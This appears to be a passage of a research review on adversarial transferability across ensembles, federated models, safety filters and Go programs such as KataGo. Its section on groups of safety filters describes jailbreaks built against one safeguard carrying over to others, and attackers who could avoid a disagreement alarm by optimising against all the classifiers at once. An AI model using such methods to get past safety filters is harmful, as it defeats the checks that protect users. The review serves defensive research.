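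The theorem covers an attacker who wants two models, F and G, to give the same chosen wrong label. A model gives that label only if its loss for the wrong label falls to its loss for the right one. Let B be the greatest gradient length, and ε now the Euclidean length of the change to the input. If the gradients stayed constant, the attack could raise the right label's loss by at most εB. It could also lower the wrong label's loss by as much as εB in one model, by moving exactly along that model's gradient.

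A single perturbation cannot follow two different gradients exactly. If the angle between them is θ, the best compromise is the direction halfway between them, whose cosine with each is cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2). For at least one model, the gap between its two losses therefore shrinks by at most εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)), where S is the largest cosine between the models' gradients at any input.

Gradients do change, however. Suppose a gradient can change by at most β for each unit of distance. A small β means a smooth model, and the changing gradients can help the attacker by at most βε². If M is the smallest loss that either model has for the wrong label on an unaltered image, then

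chance of transfer ≤ (average loss of F + average loss of G) / (M − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

provided that the bottom line is positive. The average losses are for the right labels on ordinary images. They appear because the attack can succeed on both models only if at least one of them already had a right-label loss as large as the bottom line, and accurate models have few such images.

Suppose M = 5, both average losses are 0.1, and ε and B are both 1. If the gradients are always at right angles, S = 0, and with β = 0.5 the chance of transfer is at most 0.2/2.79, or about 7%. With the gradients still at right angles, the limit rises to 68% at β = 3, and at β = 4 the theorem gives no limit. If the gradients are instead perfectly aligned and β = 0.5, the limit is 8%, so in this example smoothness affects the limit far more than the angle does.

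The paper also proves a lower limit on transfer, which is higher when gradients are more similar, and smoothness strengthens this link. Smoothness therefore makes the angle between the gradients a better guide to transfer, whether the gradients are similar or different. The training method in *TRS* penalises each pair of members by

λ₁ × |cos θ| + λ₂ × (greatest combined length of the two gradients near the training image)

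in addition to their ordinary losses. The absolute value pushes the gradients towards right angles. Without it, the penalty would favour opposed gradients, and the two models would tend to contradict each other. Short gradients tend to go with smooth models, and searching the neighbourhood of each image enforces this beyond the image itself.

*TRS* compares the robust accuracy of whole ensembles on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack that uses every member's parameters. The table combines these results with the transfer rates from Yang and colleagues, who did not test the last two methods.

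| What training keeps apart | Transfer between members, changes up to 0.03 | Robust accuracy of the ensemble, changes up to 0.01 | Robust accuracy of the ensemble, changes up to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60–70% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradients (2019 penalty) | over 80% for one pair | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Non-robust features | 3–6% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradients (2021 penalty, without smoothness) | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
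| Gradients, with smoothness | – | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The gradient penalty gave no protection without the smoothness term. Penalising gradient length only at the training images, not around them, gave 15.7% robust accuracy for changes of up to 0.01. The full method did best against this attack, but its robust accuracy fell to 0.1% at the stronger of two settings of a different attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to any one pixel.

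Smoothness can also increase transfer. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) studied the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change with its input. Lowering it made each member of an ensemble more robust but made the members more alike, so attacks transferred between them more often. This fits the *TRS* theorem, in which smoothness reduces transfer only if the gradients do not become more similar at the same time. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers of different models to be at right angles to one another. It reduced transfer and also works for ensembles with mixed architectures.

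### A different model for each user

An ensemble combines its members' outputs into one answer. In *'What's in the box?!'*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) instead proposed giving each user one model chosen at random from a set, so that someone who broke their own model would learn little about anyone else's. Of these schemes, theirs is the closest to a varied population of separate systems.

They call the models *adversarially disjoint*. Training adds a penalty whenever a step along one model's gradient raises another model's loss:

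Σ over all pairs i ≠ j of max(lossᵢ(x + ε × gradientⱼ) − lossᵢ(x), 0)

They use a second version of this transfer penalty for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and also penalise the models for having similar gradients early in training. In a set of three models trained with the similarity penalty alone, attacks built on one model left the others 21% accurate, compared with 85.9% for the transfer penalties alone and 96.2% for both.

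The main tests used CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031. A 20-step attack on one model left the others 95.8% accurate on average in a set of three and 89.9% in a set of eight. Three models trained with the prediction-diversity method scored 51.1% in a similar test. Results varied more between pairs in larger sets. Under an attack designed to transfer well, eight models averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of nearly 19 points between pairs, so the attack transferred much better between some pairs than others.

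Each disjoint model is still completely vulnerable to an attack built on it. In a set of eight, such an attack breaks the one-eighth of the population that uses that model, plus a small share of the rest, leaving an average accuracy of 78.7%. A set of adversarially trained models averaged about 55% under the same attack. These models resisted direct attacks better, but attacks spread between them more easily. They were also only 85% accurate on ordinary images, compared with more than 93% for the disjoint models.

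Attackers usually gain from using more surrogates that differ from one another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that attacks built on variants of one network tended to transfer less well than other attacks that use several surrogates, largely because the variants were too similar. But using several different surrogates gave attackers almost no advantage against the disjoint models. In a set of four, one model stayed 96.9% accurate in one test and 98.4% in another against an attack built on the other three. Training seems to have removed most of the weaknesses that the models would otherwise have shared.

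An attacker with all four models could reduce every model's accuracy to about zero using one altered version of each image, with no larger a change than before. The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to collect the models. If each purchase gives the attacker one of eight models at random, collecting half of them takes about five purchases on average, and collecting all eight takes about 22.

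The scheme also needs one developer to train all the models together. Abdelnabi and Fritz tried adding a fifth model to a finished set of four without changing the others, but this did not work well, so a developer could not easily issue a new model after a breach. They also assumed the attacker has no access to the training data.

Choosing a model at random for each query is a weaker defence if the models are alike. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested ensembles that do this. When the members had the same architecture and ordinary training, a standard attack that made no allowance for the random choice found images that fooled all of them. More diverse members withstood that attack, but a stronger standard suite of attacks still worked against them.

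### Attacks aimed at the whole group

As with a pair of models, an attacker who knows every member of an ensemble can look for one change that fools them all, even if their gradients are at right angles. If the ensemble takes a majority vote, the attacker only has to fool most of them.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and weakened all of them, including the prediction-diversity ensemble of Pang and colleagues. They were suspicious of the ensemble's original results because these showed it beating a leading adversarially trained model. The original attacks had also used only ten steps, each a tenth of the permitted change, so they could reach the full permitted change only if every step went in the same direction.

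The original paper reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.01. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, running the attack for 250 steps to 10%, and trying three times per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5%. Repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced it to 0%. The tests in *TRS* found 9.0% with a 50-step attack, so much of the original 48.4% came from stopping the attack too early.

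Two other ensembles did little better. In one, each member learned a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, and the ensemble combined their answers to identify the class. Its robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The other took a vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 1.5%.

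The same pattern appeared four years later. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) looked for diversity inside one network. They had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's earlier layers still contain mostly dog-like features, so they trained a classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers. The network also received each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts.

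Averaging the layers' answers would let an attacker succeed by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a voting rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the middle or third-highest score for each class. They reported that, without adversarial training, the defence had robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, for changes of up to 8/255. They also applied CrossMax to ten networks adapted separately from one pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, at 6/255, it gave 17 times the robust accuracy of ordinary averaging.

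Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's voting rule and randomness were causing *gradient masking*, where the gradient no longer points towards inputs that fool the model, even though such inputs exist nearby. They trained the defence with the published code and measured robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the original attack suite. They then replaced the voting rule with a plain average, built attacks on this easier version and used them against the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each picture and ran the attack for longer. Robust accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each dataset.

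An earlier version of this evaluation reported incorrect results because a bug let the changes grow far beyond the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked the single-network version, not the ten separate networks. But both versions used the voting rule that hid the gradients, so the 17-fold gain may also shrink under a better attack.

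A certified defence avoids this contest because it mathematically guarantees that no input change below a stated size can alter the answer. *CEAR* (2026) combines certification with training that makes an ensemble's members more diverse and smooths their decision boundaries. Its transfer test attacks one network at a time, so it measures how attacks spread between members, not the ensemble's resistance to a joint attack. The method also adds noise to the members' outputs to obscure their gradients, so its measured attack rates need the same scrutiny as those of Fort and Lakshminarayanan.

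### Groups of safety filters

Developers also combine filters that detect harmful text, and recent tests give conflicting results on how far an attack on one filter carries over to the others. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) optimised text against one of four safety classifiers at a time. The other three then disagreed strongly with the attacked one, so disagreement could serve as an alarm. Whether two classifiers came from the same model family explained only 1.1% of the variation in disagreement. This is weak evidence that family does not matter, because the test covered only four classifiers. An attacker who optimised against all four might not set off the alarm.

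*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defences against jailbreaks and found that attacks built against one usually worked almost as well on the others. With one separate guard model excluded, attacks scored an average of 0.717 on the defence they were built against and 0.695 on the others. Four of the seven defences did not change what the attacker was searching against, so the attacker had nothing specific to those defences to exploit. Attacks scored near zero on the guard model, whichever defence they had been built against. This protection came from the guard model's own strength rather than from diversity, since the other defences, though nominally different, failed on much the same attacks.

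## Classifiers trained apart on their own data and settings

Each ensemble in the previous section was diverse because one developer trained its members together. Separate companies' models differ without such coordination, because each company has its own data and picks its own training settings. These unplanned differences might not stop an attack. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, tested whether they do.

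The researchers divided a set of training images among three, five or seven classifiers, so that no two classifiers trained on the same image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of seven classifiers gets about 7,000. An automatic search then chose each classifier's learning rate (how far the parameters move at each training step), momentum (how much of the previous step carries over) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero). For each classifier, the search tried up to 100 combinations of these settings in each of two rounds and compared them on a fifth of that classifier's images.

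In some versions, Andreina and colleagues also randomly chose each classifier's architecture, optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) or scheduler (the rule for changing the learning rate during training). They labelled each picture by averaging the probabilities from all the classifiers in the group. For comparison, they trained ordinary ensembles with publicly available code.

The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and could not see the group's parameters. The main attack, Common Weakness, searches for one change that fools several surrogates at once. It favors changes that still work if the image shifts slightly, because these are less likely to depend on one model's quirks. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, followed by robust accuracy averaged over Common Weakness and two related attacks.

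| Classifiers in the group | Ordinary ensemble | Trained apart, same design | Trained apart, random designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88%, 31% | 87%, 60% | 85%, 66% |
| 5 | 94%, 35% | 84%, 70% | 85%, 67% |
| 7 | 94%, 37% | 81%, 74% | 82%, 73% |

Training the classifiers separately roughly doubled robust accuracy. With random designs, it also lowered ordinary accuracy by three points when there were three classifiers and by twelve when there were seven, because each classifier had fewer images to learn from.

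### Which difference mattered

To separate the effects, Andreina and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the CIFAR-10 results. In percentage points, and leaving out the small terms, it is

robust accuracy ≈ 20.6 + 2.9 × (number of classifiers) + 34.5 × T

where T is 1 if the classifiers tuned their settings independently and 0 for an ordinary ensemble. For seven classifiers, this predicts about 41% without independent tuning and 75% with it, close to the measured 37% and 74%. Random architectures added 0.8 points, random optimisers took away 0.1 and random schedulers took away 0.9. None of these three effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

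The result for architectures is surprising because other studies have found that attacks transfer less well between different architectures. The results may differ because Common Weakness searches for changes that work on several models, so it relies less on the quirks of any one architecture.

Splitting the data unevenly made no clear difference either. When some classifiers received more pictures of certain classes than others, robust accuracy was 61%, 69% and 75% for three, five and seven classifiers, almost the same as with an even split. But the split was only moderately uneven, so the result may not apply to companies whose data have little in common.

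On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the effect of independent tuning fell to 0.3 points and was no longer significant. The regression's starting value was already 94%, so the attacks hardly worked on the ordinary ensembles, leaving tuning almost nothing to improve. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the CIFAR-10 finding.

### Data, tuning or the learning rate?

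The 34.5 points seem to reflect both tuning and the amount of training data. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025) write in the conference version of their paper that they split the data in every scenario, but in both versions they attribute the ordinary ensembles' higher accuracy to each member having the complete dataset. If those members did have all the data, T marks two changes, since the classifiers that tuned themselves also saw only a share of it.

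Two of the same researchers, Zimmer and Karame (2025), later varied the data and the settings separately in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They gave every member of a group the same settings and changed one setting at a time. They ran Common Weakness on ten surrogates with various architectures and default settings, again with a limit of 8/255. The table shows ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates.

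| Target | Learning rate 0.1 (default) | Learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all the data | 95%, 0% | 89%, 31% |
| Three models, all the data | 95%, 0% | 91%, 32% |
| Seven models, all the data | 96%, 0% | 92%, 28% |
| Three models, separate shares | 92%, 7% | 83%, 66% |
| Seven models, separate shares | 86%, 63% | 74%, 67% |

Splitting the data helped even though all members had the same settings, and it helped much more with seven members than with three. So at least part of the effect that Andreina and colleagues attributed to tuning could come from splitting the data.

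Lowering the learning rate also helped, even without diversity within the target. A single model trained on all the data at a rate of 0.0002 had 49% robust accuracy, although its ordinary accuracy fell to 84%. The search in the earlier study could choose rates from 0.0001 to 0.1. Since 0.1 is a common default for a basic optimiser, tuning probably lowered the rate in many cases, and some of tuning's apparent benefit may have come from these lower rates.

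Transfer seems to depend on the difference between the target and the attacker's surrogates. Zimmer and Karame compared a surrogate trained at the default rate with targets trained at various rates. The median cosine between their gradients was about 0.25 at higher rates and fell towards zero at lower ones. A lower cosine means less transfer under the formula for small attacks. If every company chose the same low rate, their models might closely match one another, but the experiment doesn't test that case.

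Zimmer and Karame explain the benefit by showing that a low learning rate makes a model less smooth, so its gradient changes faster. They base their argument on the upper limit on transfer from *TRS*. But a less smooth target raises that limit unless the gradients also become dissimilar enough to outweigh the effect. The measured cosines therefore support their explanation better than the theorem does.

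A low rate weakens protection against a different attacker, who sends the target up to 500 queries and adjusts the image according to the answers. Robust accuracy against this attack fell from 26% for a single model at the default rate to 13% at 0.0001. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for a compromise. Their best group of five models, trained on separate, evenly split shares of the data, had 87% ordinary accuracy, 62% robust accuracy against transferred attacks and 44% against queries. Adversarial training still did better, by 7 points against transferred attacks and 24 against queries, though it took far more computing.

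The gain was smaller on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Lowering the learning rate of a single model from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy from 11% to 21%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 69% to 56%.

### A vote is not a population

Both studies' figures for groups of classifiers measure the group's combined answer, not how many members an attack fooled. The number fooled is what matters when each model belongs to a different company and makes its own decisions.

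If an altered image has a 40% chance of fooling each classifier, independently of the others, it fools a majority of three classifiers about 35% of the time and a majority of seven about 29% of the time. The vote becomes safer as the group grows, even though each classifier remains just as easy to fool. If seven companies each relied on one of these classifiers, an attacker would still fool 2.8 of them on average. Part of the improvement from three classifiers to seven may therefore come from voting, and the 66–73% in the first study is not an estimate of how many separate systems would survive an attack.

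The choice of surrogates also limits the conclusion. Andreina and colleagues argue that Common Weakness is the best strategy for an attacker who knows that the target combines many different models. Such an attacker could also copy the defender's training method by splitting a dataset, tuning a classifier on each share and using those classifiers as surrogates. Neither study reports this test. Their results therefore show good resistance to an attacker with conventionally trained surrogates, but not how much resistance would remain if the attacker copied the training method.

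### When the attacker copies the training method

Research on *federated learning* suggests that imitation can matter a lot. In this method, many parties train a model together without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the participants, each trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the parameters they send back. Google's Gboard uses federated learning to train the model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard.

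Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, attacked a federated CIFAR-10 model trained on data from 100 simulated participants. They stopped training both surrogates and targets at 90% accuracy so that accuracy differences would not affect the comparison. Attacks transferred 72% of the time when built on a surrogate trained in the usual way, with all the data in one place, and 99.8% of the time when the surrogate was also a federated model. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the rates were 54% and 96%.

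Li and colleagues found that attacks built on a conventionally trained surrogate transferred less often when they spread the data over more participants, made the participants' data less alike, or averaged more updates in each round. Most of this protection disappeared when the surrogate came from the same kind of training as the target. The target was one shared model, not a group of separate ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the classifiers of Andreina and colleagues.

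An attacker may also need little data. Li and colleagues studied attackers who participate normally in training, then use their own data to build a surrogate. A conventionally trained surrogate built with data from 20 of the 100 participants reached a transfer rate of about 90%, compared with 72% for one trained on everyone's data. They suggest that a surrogate trained on limited data can resemble the federated model more closely than a fully trained conventional one.

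### Attacks between participants

Any participant in federated learning can attack the others, and if they all have copies of the same model, a single attack should work on every copy. Participants who train alone avoid this but can't learn from one another's data.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared these two extremes with a compromise called *personalised* federated learning. The version they used assumes that everyone's data are a mixture of a few underlying types. The participants jointly train one component model for each type, and each participant combines the components using weights that suit their own data:

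participant's model = w₁ × model₁ + w₂ × model₂ + w₃ × model₃

One participant might weight the three components 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another might weight them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Their models differ only in how they mix the same components.

Kim and colleagues divided each of several datasets unevenly among simulated participants (40 for CIFAR-10) and had every participant attack every other one. Each victim classifies inputs on its own, so these results are closer to how an attack would spread through a population than the voting results are. The table shows average accuracy on the victim's own data, then on attacks from the other participants.

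| Dataset | One shared model | Personalised models | Purely local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93%, 0% | 76%, 13% | 38%, 33% |
| Celeba (photographs of celebrities) | 78%, 0% | 81%, 13% | 61%, 37% |
| Fake News (news articles) | 61%, 0% | 76%, 26% | 79%, 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31%, 1% | 34%, 3% | 29%, 4% |

Local models on CIFAR-10 lost little accuracy under attack, but their accuracy was already low. If attacks and ordinary inputs counted equally, the shared model would give the most correct answers until attacks made up about 57% of all inputs. Personalised models would do best between 57% and about 66%, and local models above that. Local training makes sense on CIFAR-10 only if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

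The two figures in each cell come from different images, because the attacks used the attacker's data. With uneven data, a victim may do worse on the attacker's images before the attack alters them. So the drop in accuracy for personalised and local models may overstate the effect of the attack.

Attacks from a local model might also fail because a model that is only 38% accurate is a poor surrogate. Another test by Kim and colleagues helps to rule this out. They trained a separate shared model from a different random start and used it to attack all three kinds of CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy fell to 2% for the original shared model and 21% for personalised models, but local models stayed at 38%, so a better surrogate was no more effective against them. The fall to 2% also shows that a different random start gives a model little protection when the data and training method are the same.

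They also used Tramèr and colleagues' measure, the gap between the distances at which two models change their answers. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was zero for copies of the shared model, 4.5 for personalised models and 24 for local ones. The attacker could change an image by at most 4.5 in straight-line distance, so the average gap was about equal to this limit for personalised models and more than five times the limit for local ones.

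This protection did not hold on CIFAR-100, where even local models classified only 4% of attacks correctly. Training models separately does not guarantee that they have different weaknesses, and the same method can give different results on different tasks.

### Sharing knowledge without sharing every weakness

Kim and colleagues let participants move gradually from a shared model to local ones by continuing to train the finished shared model on their own data. The longer participants trained, the better their models resisted one another's attacks, but accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted their small datasets.

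Personalised models can still fail together if attackers cooperate. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, three participants with different types of data attacked together by averaging their changes to the same image. This made attacks on ordinary personalised models more successful, because the three attackers together covered the components used to build every participant's model.

Adversarial training raised the personalised models' accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 13% to 48%, and the three cooperating attackers no longer had much advantage. A shared model with adversarial training reached only 30%, because attackers still had an exact copy of it. Without an attack, accuracy was 66% for the personalised models and 80% for the shared one. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that combining personalisation with adversarial training also takes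 more computing.

Sharing a model does not always improve accuracy. On the Fake News dataset, local models were more accurate than the shared one, both on ordinary articles and under attack. On Celeba, personalised models were slightly more accurate than the shared model. When participants have very different data, a single shared model may not work well for any of them.

Another way to avoid the trade-off is to choose among models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies such collections. For linear models, it proves that how well an attack transfers depends directly on how similar the two models are. In its experiments, as attacks on the most accurate model grew stronger, the model most robust to them was less and less like the attacked one. A defender could therefore gain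 some protection by picking a dissimilar model, with little loss of accuracy, provided the attacker doesn't have a surrogate close to the new model.

The most recent work suggests that uneven data gives little protection if participants keep returning to a shared model. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, studied a method called FedProx, in which each participant starts every round from the shared parameters and pays a penalty for moving away from them. They prove that

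difference between two models' losses on an attack ≤ c × (distance between their parameters)

where c limits how fast the loss can change with the parameters. They also derive a limit on that distance, which grows as the mix of classes in the two participants' data becomes less alike. The theorem works in only one direction: models with close parameters must respond similarly, but distant ones may respond similarly too.

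In their experiments, attacks transferred less well between participants with more distant parameters or less similar data. Wiedeman and Wang found no such link with parameter distance, but they trained separate pairs of networks, while FedProx participants return to common parameters every round. The differences between participants were still far too small to stop the attacks. Models without a defence were less than 1% accurate under attacks of up to 8/255, whether the data was even or uneven. Adversarial training raised accuracy to between 45% and 49% for uneven CIFAR-10 data, and adding the researchers' own filter for input images raised it to between 50% and 57%.

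## Go programs with the same blind spot

The participants in the federated experiments each held part of one dataset, and many of them shared a model. Programs that play the board game Go have less in common, but they still shared a serious weakness. Different groups built them, and each program learned mostly from games against itself, so each largely produced its own training data.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's whole group by filling its last liberty.

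### How the programs learn, and how one of them lost

The strongest Go programs follow the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each possible next move, and estimates who will win. Before moving, the program uses the network to explore likely continuations, and each position it examines counts as one search step. The search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone, so developers train the network to predict the search's preferred moves and the winner of each game. The improved network then plays more games against itself, and the cycle repeats.

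A Go program trained through self-play learns only from positions that its own style of play tends to produce, so it can keep weaknesses that self-play ought to remove. A trick that beats the program should also win games during training, and idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies but could not read its parameters, so its access was between white-box and black-box.

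The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary used what they call a *cyclic* attack. The adversary sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. A human player would capture the small group inside in time, but KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

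The adversary used 600 search steps per move and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 steps, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the version with the passing rule. When KataGo used 10 million steps, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it wins by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing well.

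### The finished attack and the idea behind it

Wang and colleagues then played the same adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 search steps per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These samples are too small to show which program is more vulnerable. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

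The adversary loses to amateurs, so even a few wins are surprising. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 essay about the attack, one of the researchers said the adversary had won these games by capturing rings. David Wu, who created KataGo, reported there that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all badly misjudged positions with rings when he tested them. Wu thought the adversary won so rarely mainly because its training had tuned it to KataGo. Programs also tend to play different moves, which can make a ring easier or harder to set up.

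A fully trained attack can fail even against an older version of the same program. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won almost every game against the latest version when KataGo did no search. By the end of the adversary's training, it won only about 22% of games against an earlier version.

People had more success than the adversary at using the attack on other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. That bot ran a customised KataGo, so these games show only that a person can learn the attack. Pelrine's victory over Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps is better evidence that the attack works on separately trained programs. Other people have since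 used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, though Wang and colleagues give no win rates.

A Go attack has no fixed input to copy, since the attacker has to respond to each move. The nearest equivalent to reusing an altered image on a second classifier is playing the same adversary against a second program, and this seldom worked. The adversary's strategy transferred much better. Replacing KataGo with Leela Zero would have cut losses to this adversary from 97% to about 6%, but a skilled player who knew the ring strategy could still have won.

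### A program with a different architecture

All these programs probably use convolutional networks, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points on the board. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this design caused the blind spot. They built a program around a *vision transformer*, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch on games against itself. It won two of three games against professional players. The table compares its results with those of the earlier programs.

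| Attacker | Target | Target's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversary | KataGo (2022) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original adversary | Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 6.1% |
| Original adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 3.5% |
| Original adversary | Transformer program | 512 | 2.5% |
| Adversary retrained on the transformer program | Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

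The last two rows understate how much retraining helped, because the transformer program used 128 times as much search against the retrained adversary, and more search usually makes these attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program is slightly weaker than the best human players at 32,768 search steps and stronger than them at 65,536.

Retraining is procedure transfer, a fresh search on the new target, though starting from the old attack seems to have reduced the computing needed. It took about 409 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about 2,223 for the original adversary. The new adversary also built rings, which is not surprising because it was trained from one that already did.

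Pelrine's win against the transformer program at 65,536 steps is therefore cleaner evidence that the strategy carries over. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website, Pelrine shaped the group inside the ring like the inside groups in some of the original adversary's wins. This was the easiest to carry out of the human attacks Tseng and colleagues describe.

The transformer program shared another weakness with earlier programs. One of the professionals, Ryan Li, beat it after playing the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo had handled badly. KataGo's developers had fixed this by adding positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer program never trained on those positions and made similar mistakes.

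### Why the programs share the weakness

Wu attributes the blind spot to the network's convolutional design and a shortage of training examples. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method counts each liberty once in a branching line of stones, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so a group with six liberties might appear to have twelve and look safe. A more careful method would be harder to learn, and Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the network trains on few positions that require it.

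Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. Breaking the ring while leaving the rest of the position much the same usually corrected KataGo's evaluation. But the transformer program behaved the same way. In a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning, it put White's chance of winning at 79.9% after 512 search steps. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Convolutions are not necessary for the weakness, although they may make it worse. The transformer program also kept KataGo's input features, output layers and training recipe, so it differed less from KataGo than a program that another group designed from scratch would.

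Another experiment suggests that architecture affects how severe the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions that already contained rings and played each position 30 times against the original adversary. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games and the mixed network lost 23.9%. However, they did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the transformer program of Tseng and colleagues also looked safe until someone retrained the adversary against it.

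Both of these networks learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The convolutional one still misjudged rings, so self-play cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues had considered self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring unusual positions. Large rings are also rare in human games, and a shortage of examples would explain why programs trained either way misjudge them.

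But a shortage of examples doesn't explain everything. When developers added many ring positions to the training data, the networks learned to handle those positions but still lost to variations on them. A person who understands one ring attack can usually defend against the others. This suggests a broader problem with how neural networks generalise, but no experiment has yet separated that problem from the effects of self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents.

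### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 steps of search. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive defence on a copy of the 2022 version. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

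Each defence worked against attacks the program had trained on but failed against an adversary with further training. All the attacks in the table use rings.

| Defended program | Retrained adversary's wins at 4,096 steps | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 steps |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 steps |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 steps |
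| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 steps |

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the nine-round program, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defences to stop them.

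Some of these attacks also worked against other defended programs without retraining, but not equally well in both directions. The adversary trained on the nine-round program won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 steps. A ring adversary trained on the December version won only 5% against the nine-round program. Both targets descend from KataGo's main training run, so they are much more closely related than KataGo and Leela Zero.

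One attack on the December 2023 version worked without rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against that version at 512 steps, but none against the 2022 KataGo or the transformer program, even when they used only four steps. So the programs have individual weaknesses as well as a shared one, much as Nakkiran found with image classifiers.

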